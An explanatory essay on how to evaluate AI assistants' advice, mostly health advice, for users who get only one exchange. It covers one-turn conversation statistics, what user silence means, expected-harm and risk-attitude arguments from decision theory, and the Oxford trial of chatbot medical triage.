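# Evaluating AI advice when the user has only one interaction

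## When is one exchange all a user gets?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini about homework, code, debts, legal trouble and symptoms. Most evaluations of these assistants provide either a complete description of a case or a simulated user who keeps replying for as long as the assistant keeps asking. But many real users send one incomplete message, act on the answer and never return, and some have no way to return.

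Evaluating advice for users who get only one exchange means measuring how much that one answer helps or harms them. A reply that starts a conversation well, such as a sensible question about symptoms, may not help a person who never responds. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians can often agree on what a case needed, and a finding about chest pain may not apply to tenancy law.

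### Basic terms and an example

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. A session is a continuous conversation of one or more turns. A single-shot interaction is an exchange after which the user gets no further help from the assistant before acting.

Anyone with a log of what users and the assistant wrote can count turns and sessions. Single-shot interactions are harder to count because the definition depends on what the user does afterwards, which the log doesn't record. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg, boils it, and comes back an hour later to ask about mayonnaise had a single-shot interaction about the egg. If they had instead closed the app after one message, had doubts, and opened a new session before boiling the egg, the interaction would not have been single-shot, even though the log would contain a one-turn session.

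A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed method of grading, so that different assistants' scores can be compared. Medical benchmarks often consist of vignettes, which are short written cases that give a patient's age, symptoms and some history. A common task is triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where to get it. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more. For example, an assistant over-triages if it sends a healthy adult with a two-day cold to the emergency department, which wastes the person's evening and may leave them with a large bill.

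Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes has been vomiting since morning, has no working glucose meter and can send only one message. Their body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood, so they have to inject it. Illness can make their usual dose too low or too high. With too little insulin, the body burns fat instead of sugar and the blood turns acidic. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, also causes vomiting and can become life-threatening within a day. With too much insulin for the food that stays down, blood sugar can fall far enough to cause a seizure. A nurse would ask for a meter reading almost at once, but this person cannot give one. If they cannot keep fluids down, they need emergency care whatever the reading would have been. Advice to rest, sip water and ring the clinic tomorrow would be dangerous under-triage.

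### Cannot return, does not return, returns too late

Some users can send only one message. One may be using the phone of a neighbour who is about to leave for work. A caller on a voice line that charges by the minute may have credit for only one question, and hears the answer once with no way to replay it. Someone with a free account may reach the usage limit with that message. A person in detention may have a few minutes with a device before a guard collects it. If the assistant responds with a question, for example about blood sugar, these users can't reply and get no advice.

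Presumably, far more users could write again but don't. They think the answer is complete, feel too ill to type, get distracted, or don't notice that the assistant was waiting for a reply. In the log they look the same as people who had to give the phone back, but the difference matters a great deal to an evaluator. The reply rate, meaning the probability that a user answers a question the assistant asks, is zero for people who can't write again. Researchers could estimate the rate for people who drift off, and a better-written answer might raise it.

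Some users do return, but too late for even perfect advice to apply to the decision they had to make. The person with diabetes follows the advice to wait and writes again at three in the morning, much sicker. In other fields, the user may have done something irreversible, such as making a bank transfer that has gone through. A deadline can also pass, as when a tenant learns on Friday that the answer to an eviction claim was due on Thursday.

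Because of this last group, conversation length is not a reliable way to identify users who get only one exchange. The person who writes again at three in the morning is logged as a user with two turns, and so looks like an engaged user whose problem the assistant had a chance to fix. Counting one-turn conversations therefore misses some of the people who matter most here. It also includes many people with low-stakes questions, such as what the capital of Mongolia is. It is still the only count that anyone has published at scale.

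### How often conversations stop after one turn

Published shares of one-turn conversations run from about a quarter to about four fifths, depending on who is asking and where.

For health questions, the most direct count comes from HealthChat-11K, a collection of about 11,000 real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for health information. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered it from two older public chat archives, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M. Of these conversations, 55% had one turn, 18% had two, 9% had three and 18% had four or more. So 45% continued after the first answer, 60% of those continued after the second, and two thirds of those that reached a third turn went further. A conversation is therefore most likely to stop after the first answer, and people who continue past it tend to keep going.

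Roughly 6,000 of the 11,000 conversations have only one turn, but they supply only about a quarter of the archive's 25,000 or so user messages. A researcher who samples test items by message will therefore mostly study people who continued past the first exchange, whereas sampling by conversation would yield a majority who stopped there.

The 55% figure probably doesn't generalize well. People in these archives chose to use a non-standard interface, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* that this skews such collections toward technical users. Paruchuri and colleagues kept only English conversations, and they concede that a question about the medical literature may come from a patient, a student or a researcher. Some of the chats are also years old. Weaker assistants may have made people send more clarifying messages or leave after one bad answer, so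 the figure could be too high or too low for today's assistants.

Conversation lengths in other collections differ mainly because of how the conversations were selected. *ShareChat* (2025) is a dataset of 142,808 conversations that users had made public. Its conversations average 4.62 turns with a median of two, while the median in both WildChat and LMSYS is one. This is expected, since few people share a chat that consists of one question and an uninteresting answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used ShareChat and a later edition of WildChat and report means of 6.9 and 3.3 exchanges per conversation. These means are higher because the study examined how users respond to answers and dropped every answer that drew no response, which excludes all one-turn conversations. That design suits their question, but their averages can't be used to estimate how many people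 leave after one answer.

When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Some of the people who leave after one turn presumably have doubts too, but the assistant never gets to address them. The answers also give these people little to check on their own. About 32% of the answers in this sample invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

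By contrast, a customer seeking a refund has a reason to continue the conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on an AI agent that handles real customer service conversations. Real customers took a median of three turns, and 24.3% of their conversations had only one user turn. Simulated customers in the same work took a median of six turns and wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers.

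At the other extreme, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. Patients who booked online with a doctor in the part of the experiment that allowed chatbot access had a 50% chance of receiving a personal link to a medical chatbot. The link arrived right after booking, on average about a day before the appointment, and expired after the visit. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link, and 81.5% of the conversations had one turn. Two thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a cause, the kind of request that leads a doctor to ask follow-up questions.

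This case falls between the categories. Patients could write to the chatbot again until their appointment, though most did not, and the link stopped working afterward. But a single exchange with the chatbot was not their only chance at help, because they were about to see a physician who had a decent chance of correcting any error in its answer. Access to the chatbot still changed what the doctors prescribed. Most of the patients were also new to this sort of tool. Of those who came to the hospital, 44% worked as farmers, and the researchers chose a largely rural population partly because few of them would already be using AI.

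Even so, the typical account holder comes back to an assistant after the first conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories, running up to February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median participant had 60 conversations, and the middle half had between 15 and 193. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a companion paper on the same histories, reports that 754 of the participants had talked to ChatGPT about health at least once, and that the median among those was five such conversations.

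That finding is limited in two ways. The researchers recruited active ChatGPT users through a crowdworking platform, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up, and most people who would have to borrow a phone to use it. Also, five health conversations over as much as three years may well be about five different problems, each discussed only once. Someone can use an assistant for years and still never return to a question in time for a correction to matter.

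Most users of a Nepali chatbot appear to have had only one conversation with it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,035 users and 10,535 conversations. If each user had at least one conversation, the other 1,500 conversations came from at most 1,500 returning users, so at least 7,535 users, or 83%, had only one.

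The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can work out from these data what share of Nepali users, left to themselves, would ask one question and stop. Field workers recruited the users at schools, mothers' groups, community meetings and the monthly meetings of health volunteers. They explained the chatbot in workshop-style sessions, supervised people who needed help and paid participants a little mobile airtime. Each user chatted for around 30 minutes. Sharma and colleagues describe no invitation to come back, and people came once because they attended a session somebody had organised. In 1,785 of the conversations the user filled in the demographic form and left, and in another 357 the chatbot was inactive, so some of the 1,500 extra conversations may just be restarts. For the main analysis, the team then kept only conversations with more than one exchange.

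The Nepali work is more informative about what a person gets from a single visit. Reproductive health experts judged 35.1% of the conversations "proper", meaning accurate, adequate and free of the other faults on their list. Missing content made up 74% of the usability faults they flagged. (The paper describes this as a share of all responses, but the figures for the five kinds of fault add up to 100%, and 74% incomplete plus 35.1% proper would exceed 100%.) Answers were incomplete partly because the developers had capped their length, and 65% broke off mid-sentence. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but a user who leaves after one answer still can't ask for what it left out.

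There is plenty of recent data on what people ask the large commercial assistants, but less on how long they stay. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026 by purpose, device and hour, but gives no figures on length. Questions about personal symptoms and emotional health rise in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. One in seven questions about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or a parent. A worried parent at eleven at night has few people to check an answer with, so a one-turn conversation at that hour is more likely than most to be the whole consultation, though this is an inference from the timing that Microsoft's data cannot confirm.

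AI search summaries come closest to a pure single answer, because the user gets a short paragraph above the search results without starting a conversation. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. Users ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% without, and clicked a link inside the summary on 1%.

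Some people surely ended their session because the summary gave them what they needed. But a session counts as ended here when someone leaves the browser for five seconds or more, even to answer the door. Google also showed summaries for 53% of searches of ten words or more and only 8% of searches of one or two words, so the pages with summaries came from a different kind of question. People may be more likely to stop after those questions whether or not they see a summary.

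### What silence means

Suppose a log ends after the assistant's first answer. Did the answer work?

Web search researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. They use the term "abandonment" for when a user looks at a page of results and clicks on nothing. Some users leave because the page already answered their question, as when someone searches for tomorrow's weather and sees the forecast at the top. Researchers call this good abandonment, though for a long time they took abandonment as a sign that the search had failed. Some of the 26% in Pew's data must be good abandonment, and many of the one-turn conversations in HealthChat-11K must have ended for the same reason.

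In a parallel from psychotherapy, clinics tended to count patients who came only once as dropouts. Moshe Talmon, a psychologist in California, followed up his own single-session patients and found that most were satisfied and had left because they had got what they came for. This suggests that not returning doesn't necessarily mean the session failed, although former patients may overstate their satisfaction out of politeness to the therapist who contacts them.

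A deeper reason for caution in borrowing either idea is that the user may be unable to judge the advice. The person who wanted the weather will find out tomorrow whether the forecast was right, and a therapy patient can fairly judge whether life has become more bearable. But the person with diabetes who is told to rest and ring the clinic in the morning might well feel relieved, close the app and give the answer a thumbs-up, whether or not the advice was right. Economists call such services credence goods because buyers cannot easily judge their quality, even after buying. Chen and colleagues treat health care as a standard example. When a user of such a service doesn't come back, an observer can't tell whether the user was well served or misled, and for some hours the user may not be able to tell either.

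Most users leave without commenting on the advice, whether they have sent one message or six, so their messages rarely show what they thought of it. In HealthChat-11K, 1.23% of conversations contain a positive reaction from the user, and 1.99% contain disagreement or a negative reaction.

Paruchuri and colleagues describe a conversation in which a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home. The assistant correctly answered that only professionals should do this, but then gave instructions for doing it. If a parent stops replying after an answer like that, we can't tell from the log whether the warning dissuaded them or they followed the instructions.

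An evaluator can grade the answer alone, without considering the user's reaction. This is reasonable, but the grader may lack facts about the user that affect whether the answer is safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies in 15,555 real health conversations, and it rated roughly one in five of the conversations high-risk. They then took the conversations for which the user's earlier chats had revealed something relevant to health, such as a chronic illness or a medicine, and had the model rate them again with that history supplied. About a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. A first-time user has no earlier chats, so the record may not mention an ulcer or a pregnancy, and then neither the assistant nor the grader can take it into account. These ratings are a model's judgments of risk, and the researchers note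 that they never observed a health outcome.

Researchers also can't tell from a log whether the user asked elsewhere. The exported chats that Biswas and Lin studied contain no record of clicks on sources or of independent browsing, so a user who checked the answer on a hospital's website looks the same as one who accepted it without checking. Surveys provide a little of this missing information. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, a report on polling by West Health and Gallup, found that a quarter of Americans have used an AI tool for health information or advice. Of those who use it this way, 59% do so to research a problem before seeing a doctor, which puts them in roughly the position of the patients in Sichuan. But about 14 million US adults say they skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or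 social media* cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional.

That 42% is the best available indication of how often people don't follow up an assistant's advice with a clinician, but not following up is sometimes the right decision, as it is for a stiff neck. The poll also doesn't separate people who sent one message from people who talked with the assistant for a week, so multiplying the 42% by the 55% from HealthChat-11K would not give the share of users who had a single exchange and then acted alone.

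Finding out what happened to a silent user takes a second source of data. Talmon went back to his patients and asked. Chen and colleagues linked the chatbot's logs to the hospital's records, so they could see which drugs and tests followed and whether patients returned to the hospital within two weeks. Patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They may have recovered, but the researchers say they cannot rule out that these patients stopped seeking care there.

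## Does a single chance change what counts as good advice?

A patient in the Sichuan experiment who got a wrong answer from the chatbot was about to see a doctor who might correct it. The same answer will do more harm, on average, to someone who acts on it without consulting anyone else.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

A short formula captures the difference:

expected harm = p × (1 − d) × H

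Here p is the error rate, the share of cases in which the assistant gives harmful advice. The recovery rate, d, is the share of those errors that someone corrects before they do harm. H is the harm from one uncorrected error.

Suppose assistant A errs in 5% of cases, and 80% of its errors are caught in time. Assistant B errs in 3% of cases, but only 20% of its errors are caught, because it writes polished, final-sounding answers that people rarely question. A then leaves 5% × 0.2 = 1.0% of its users with an uncorrected error, and B leaves 3% × 0.8 = 2.4%, so A is better for people who have some way of catching errors. For people who have no way of catching them, the rates are 5% for A and 3% for B, so B is better.

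These numbers are made up, and real recovery rates would be hard to measure from logs. But the ranking of two assistants can depend on who uses them. If some users have no chance of correction and the rest have the recovery rates above, B does less harm overall when more than about 41% of users have no chance of correction. The share of one-turn conversations in a log doesn't measure that percentage, since many of those people could have written again or asked somebody else.

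Setting d to zero is also too pessimistic for most single-shot interactions. The user can no longer be corrected in the chat, but a pharmacist may still query a dose, or a sister may say that the advice sounds wrong. Suppose A's later turns catch 75% of its errors and other people catch 20% of the rest, for the original total of 80%. B's later turns catch none of its errors, and other people again catch 20%.

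| Who can correct errors | Uncorrected errors, A | Uncorrected errors, B |
|---|---|---|
| The chat and other people | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Other people only | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Nobody | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Help from other people lowers the harm from both assistants, but it doesn't restore A's lead. As long as other people catch the same share of each assistant's errors, the assistant that makes fewer errors is still better.

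That share may well differ, because some errors are more visible than others. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose of a medicine the user comes in to buy, which is an error of commission. But if the advice fails to tell someone to go to hospital, an error of omission, the user may stay in bed, where no professional sees them. If other people caught half of A's errors and a tenth of B's, A would leave 2.5% uncorrected and B 2.7%, so A would again do better.

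The formula can also mislead if an evaluator puts overall averages into it. Suppose half of an assistant's errors do 10 units of harm and someone catches 90% of them, while the other half do 100 units and someone catches 10%. The average error does 45.5 units of harm after correction. Multiplying the average harm of 55 by the average share uncaught, one half, gives only 27.5. It is safer to calculate the harm for each kind of error separately and then add the results.

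### One draw from the pack

An error does more harm on average when there is no later chance to correct it, so even someone who cares only about averages has a reason to be more careful. Whether a person with one chance should be more careful than the averages justify is a separate question. The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to compare the expected value of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This method is easier to defend for someone who will make the same choice thousands of times than for someone who will make it once.

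The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce posed the problem in 1878. A man must draw one card, either from a pack of twenty-five red cards and one black or from a pack of twenty-five black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. Peirce thought it would be foolish to deny that the man should draw from the mostly red pack. But Peirce also held that a probability is a ratio across many cases, and this man will never draw again. If he gets the black card, it is no comfort that most people in his place would have got a red one. Peirce concluded that the man can choose logically only if he cares about everyone who might ever face such a draw.

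Peirce still held this view 25 years later. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), he thinks it fair to reassure a woman afraid of boarding a steamer by telling her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger. But he calls it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of chances shows what is wise in an individual case.

One can avoid Peirce's difficulty by treating a probability as a degree of belief, because a person can have a degree of belief about a single draw. Peirce knew that view and rejected it. On either view the man should choose the mostly red pack, so having a single chance is no reason to ignore the odds. But the example can't settle whether he should be extra cautious. Both packs offer the same two outcomes and one has better odds of the good one, so a reckless gambler and a very timid person would choose the same pack.

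Caution starts to matter when the option with the better average also has the worse possible outcome. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet on one coin toss, in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A single toss gains $50 on average but loses money half the time. A hundred tosses gain $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

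Samuelson thought this combination was irrational. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth the series might leave him with, he would want to refuse the last toss after playing 99. A series of 100 is therefore worse for him than a series of 99, which is worse than a series of 98 for the same reason, and so on down to no tosses at all. The proof assumes that he maximises expected utility, which is the average of how much each outcome is worth to him. Samuelson warns that it doesn't apply to someone who would start accepting single tosses once he was a little richer.

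The colleague liked the long series because he was almost certain to come out ahead. Samuelson objects to generalising this into a rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Someone who followed the rule would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars with a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose one gamble is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, and a second is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. Under the rule, the first gamble is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than the second. Yet the second is better than the first, because it turns out better about three times in four.

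This objection also applies to ranking assistants by how often graders prefer one's answer to another's. Such a ranking could favour an assistant whose advice is slightly better for 51 of 100 users and disastrous for the other 49.

In 1981 the psychologist Lola Lopes questioned whether long-run averages should govern short-run decisions. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, describe her computer simulation of businesses that sold plays of the St. Petersburg game for $100 each. The seller tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, doubling each time. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, and the length has no limit, so the expected payout is infinite. A business that sells this game for $100 should eventually go bankrupt, but after a million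 sales each, 90 of the 100 simulated businesses were still in profit.

Lopes's example is a good reason to doubt that an infinitely long run matters to anyone with a finite number of chances. But it doesn't support extra caution, because the businesses did well by ignoring a disaster too rare to have happened to most of them yet. A user with chest pain who reasoned the same way would stay at home because the pain is probably nothing serious.

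Wedell and Bockenholt explain the lunch colleague's choice by an aspiration level, a target he wanted to be reasonably sure of reaching. If his target was to avoid losing money, he would miss it half the time with one toss and hardly ever with a hundred. Tversky and Bar-Hillel replied to Lopes in *Risk* (1983) with a related psychological point, that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and that moving the point can reverse their preferences. Both accounts make sense of the colleague's behaviour, but neither gives an adviser much reason to copy it.

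### One patient or a thousand

Doctors face a similar choice, because they treat patients one at a time but often follow guidelines based on results for groups. In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians and students often chose differently when they considered one patient than when they considered a group of comparable patients. *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?* (DeKay, Hershey and colleagues, 2006) describes one of their scenarios, which involved a woman with a blood condition. Students were more likely to recommend a treatment that was risky but had a good average result when they were deciding for one woman than when they were deciding for many women like her. The lunch colleague had the opposite preference and would take the risk only if it was repeated many times.

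The finding has not held up well. DeKay and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to replicate the blood-condition scenario failed despite ample statistical power. They also cite a 1994 study in which physicians were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline.

In one experiment, 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, with 10 as the worst rank, either for one patient or for 1,000. Every vaccine was better on average than no vaccine, but each could cause a reaction that the instructions described as twice as bad as flu. The no-vaccine option had a mean rank of 8.39 for one patient and 8.18 for 1,000, and the difference was not statistically significant.

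Participants were still more cautious than the averages justified. They tended to rank one vaccine below no vaccine, although it did less total harm. Per 1,000 patients, it left 250 with flu and 150 with a reaction. Counting each reaction double gives the equivalent of 550 cases of flu, compared with 600 cases without a vaccine. So participants gave up some average benefit to avoid the worst outcome, but there is little sign that they did so more for a single patient.

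In 1992, Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for chronic knee pain when they considered repeated treatments of the same patient. DeKay and colleagues suggest that people may be unwilling to add up outcomes across patients as they would add up winnings. A good month can make up for a bad month in the same patient, but not for another patient's bad reaction.

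Samuelson makes a similar distinction about insurance. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Dividing the risk among more owners protects them, because each bears a smaller part of any loss. He thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Patients can't divide the risk of following medical advice this way. Even if a million people consult the same assistant, a person who has a stroke can't share it with the others.

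### The developer's average and the user's outcome

A company that builds an assistant might reply that the single user's predicament is irrelevant. Its policy will produce millions of answers, and across that many, the average result will be very close to the expected one.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows why this reply is strong. In her example, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. The team can save one person for certain at one accident, or go to the other for a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, yet many human coordinators would take the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a designer settles a hundred such cases at once. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always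 gambling would save 150 on average and almost never fewer than 100.

Each gamble has even odds of saving two more people or one fewer than the certain rescue. This is the same as the lunch bet, with each life in place of $100, so the chance that a hundred gambles save fewer people than a hundred certain rescues is again about 1 in 2,300. Thoma concludes that someone who controls enough of these decisions should be risk neutral, which means considering only the average outcome.

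But the user controls only one decision and has to live with its actual outcome, not the average across a hundred. Thoma argues that an artificial agent acting for an individual should have room for "pure" risk aversion, which means accepting a lower expected value to avoid the worst outcomes, even after counting every outcome at its full worth. She doesn't think the two positions can be reconciled, because agents that are cautious in each case will almost certainly do worse in total, while risk-neutral agents will make choices that even thoughtful users would have rejected.

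When people ask about their own health, what is best for the individual and what gives the best total conflict in fewer cases than the rescue example suggests. If only one bad outcome is at stake, the advice that minimises its probability achieves both. The two can conflict when the advice trades a small, likely harm against a large, unlikely one.

Suppose a set of symptoms signals an emergency in 1 case in 1,000. Going to hospital causes the user 1 unit of harm in money and lost sleep, and missing an emergency causes 500. Staying at home then causes 0.5 units of harm on average, so an adviser who wants to minimise average harm would say to stay. A cautious user might prefer to accept 1 unit of harm to rule out 500. But if the developer gave that cautious advice to a million people with these symptoms, it would send all of them to hospital to catch 1,000 emergencies, and the people with emergencies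 would have to wait behind the others.

Much of this disagreement may be about the size of H, the harm from a missed emergency. If a missed emergency does 1,500 units of harm rather than 500, going to hospital is also better on average, and the disagreement disappears. An evaluator should check that the harm of the worst outcome is fully counted before deciding that a user with one chance deserves extra caution. How to build these weights into a score and whether to report the worst cases separately are questions about metrics.

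The developer's reply also works only if errors are independent, as Thoma assumes in her examples. Suppose the rescue centre relies on one map for all hundred decisions, with a 50% chance that the map is wrong and every gamble fails. Gambling still saves 150 people on average, but it is now equally likely to save 300 people or nobody. Similarly, an assistant that misunderstands an illness can repeat its mistake to everyone who describes that illness, and adding more users doesn't make those errors average out.

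Another question is whose attitude to risk the assistant should follow. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes an AI agent that acts as the user's proxy from one that works as an off-the-shelf tool, a distinction that affects how the agent should treat risk. A proxy would need to know how cautious its user is, which is hard to learn from one message. For such cases, Thoma mentions the principle of using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Advice can accommodate different attitudes to risk more easily than a self-driving car can, because the user makes the final choice. The assistant can recommend staying at home, say that about 1 person in 1,000 with these symptoms is in danger, and let a more cautious user seek care anyway.

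### Keeping a choice open

Irreversible steps call for caution for a different reason, which applies even to someone who cares only about averages. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, where nobody can undo the development and better information about its consequences will arrive later. Their argument, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restate in *Quasi-Option Value*, is that someone who compares the options using only today's estimates undervalues leaving the land alone, because they could then decide again when they know more. The quasi-option value is the correction for this. An irreversible step can still be the better choice, since the benefits of acting now may be larger.

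OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that the extra value of keeping a choice open requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If nothing will ever resolve the uncertainty, there is nothing to gain by delay. A user with only one message can still get this extra value, because they can learn from other sources after the assistant's only reply. For example, a fever may rise or fall, a rash may spread, or a letter may arrive from the court.

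Suppose a parent with a feverish child can send one message. There is a 10% chance that the illness is serious. Going to hospital costs 10 units of harm, whether or not the child needs it. A serious illness that goes untreated costs 200. If the parent waits and goes as soon as the child's breathing becomes laboured, a serious illness costs 30 for the delay plus 10 for the trip. The expected harm of each plan is then:

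- go now: 10
- stay at home whatever happens: 10% × 200 = 20
- stay at home, but go if breathing becomes laboured: 10% × 40 = 4

Being able to learn from the child's breathing reduces the harm of staying at home by 16 units, which makes staying 6 units better than going now. The 16 units are the quasi-option value, or the value of learning if one waits, and the 6 units are the net advantage of waiting after counting that learning. Traeger (2014) separates these two quantities, which economists have often confused.

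The parent gets this benefit only by noticing the change in breathing, knowing what it means and still being able to reach a hospital. If the parent manages all three in only half of serious cases, the average loss from waiting is 12 units and going now is better. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the parent recognises the sign and acts on it in more than 62.5% of serious cases. A parent with no transport after midnight and a neighbour with a car should therefore get different advice, even if their children have identical symptoms.

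Some information arrives only if the user acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for taking some action, though a small one is often enough. A programmer who wants to know whether a script will delete the right files can run it on a copy of the files first and see the result without asking the assistant again.

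Sometimes acting now keeps more choices open than waiting does. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay is also irreversible. For the person with type 1 diabetes who can't keep fluids down, staying at home is harder to reverse than going to hospital. They can leave the hospital if the tests come back normal, but if they stay home and their blood turns acidic overnight, they can't recover the lost treatment time.

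In an ordinary conversation, the parent of the feverish child could report the change in breathing and ask what to do. With a single message, the assistant has to address that change before it happens by giving a conditional plan, which says what to do in each of several cases. "Stay at home tonight" and "stay at home tonight, but go to hospital if breathing becomes laboured" recommend the same immediate action. With the numbers above, the expected harm is 20 units if the parent follows the first and 4 if the parent follows the second. A grader who checks only whether the assistant chose home or hospital would give both answers the same mark.

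## What happens when people consult a chatbot once about their health or personal life?

The calculation about the feverish child assumed that the parent describes the illness well, understands the answer and does what it recommends. Real users can fail at any of these steps. Researchers can only measure how often they do by running trials in which people make the final decision.

### The Oxford trial

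In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but its 1,298 UK participants took part between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid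 haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Chatbot users could send as many messages as they liked, so their task was easier than that of someone limited to one message, but they had to decide at the end of one sitting.

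| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

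Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named relevant conditions much less often. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models, which implies a success rate in the mid-forties. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of answers across all groups were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario required.

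*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), the press release for the trial, describes chatbots as "less helpful than search engines". The trial found this difference when people tried to name conditions, but not when they decided where to go for care.

For someone who consults a chatbot only once, the drop in choosing the right level of care matters more than the larger drop, of 60 percentage points, in naming conditions. A person with a bleed around the brain who suspects meningitis and calls an ambulance has still made the right decision. The models alone chose the wrong level of care more than four times in ten, so participants would often have gone to the wrong place even if they had always copied the model's choice.

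The scoring may also exaggerate the drop in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for all relevant conditions will probably list more, which gives it more chances of a match.

The control group had good help available, since the NHS website is meant to answer this sort of question. The result may not apply to people who could only guess without a chatbot.

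Participants who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes. This is unsurprising because medical advice is a credence good, meaning that people have difficulty judging its quality even after they receive it.

### Where the help got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time in conversation with participants, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

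To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. One participant given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

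Someone who sends only one message can't add details later, so the assistant would have had to work from an incomplete description in about half of these cases. That estimate is rough because it comes from only thirty transcripts, and the true share could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Real patients may well leave out more, because nobody has written their symptoms down for them, but they know how they feel and have a stronger reason to get the answer right.

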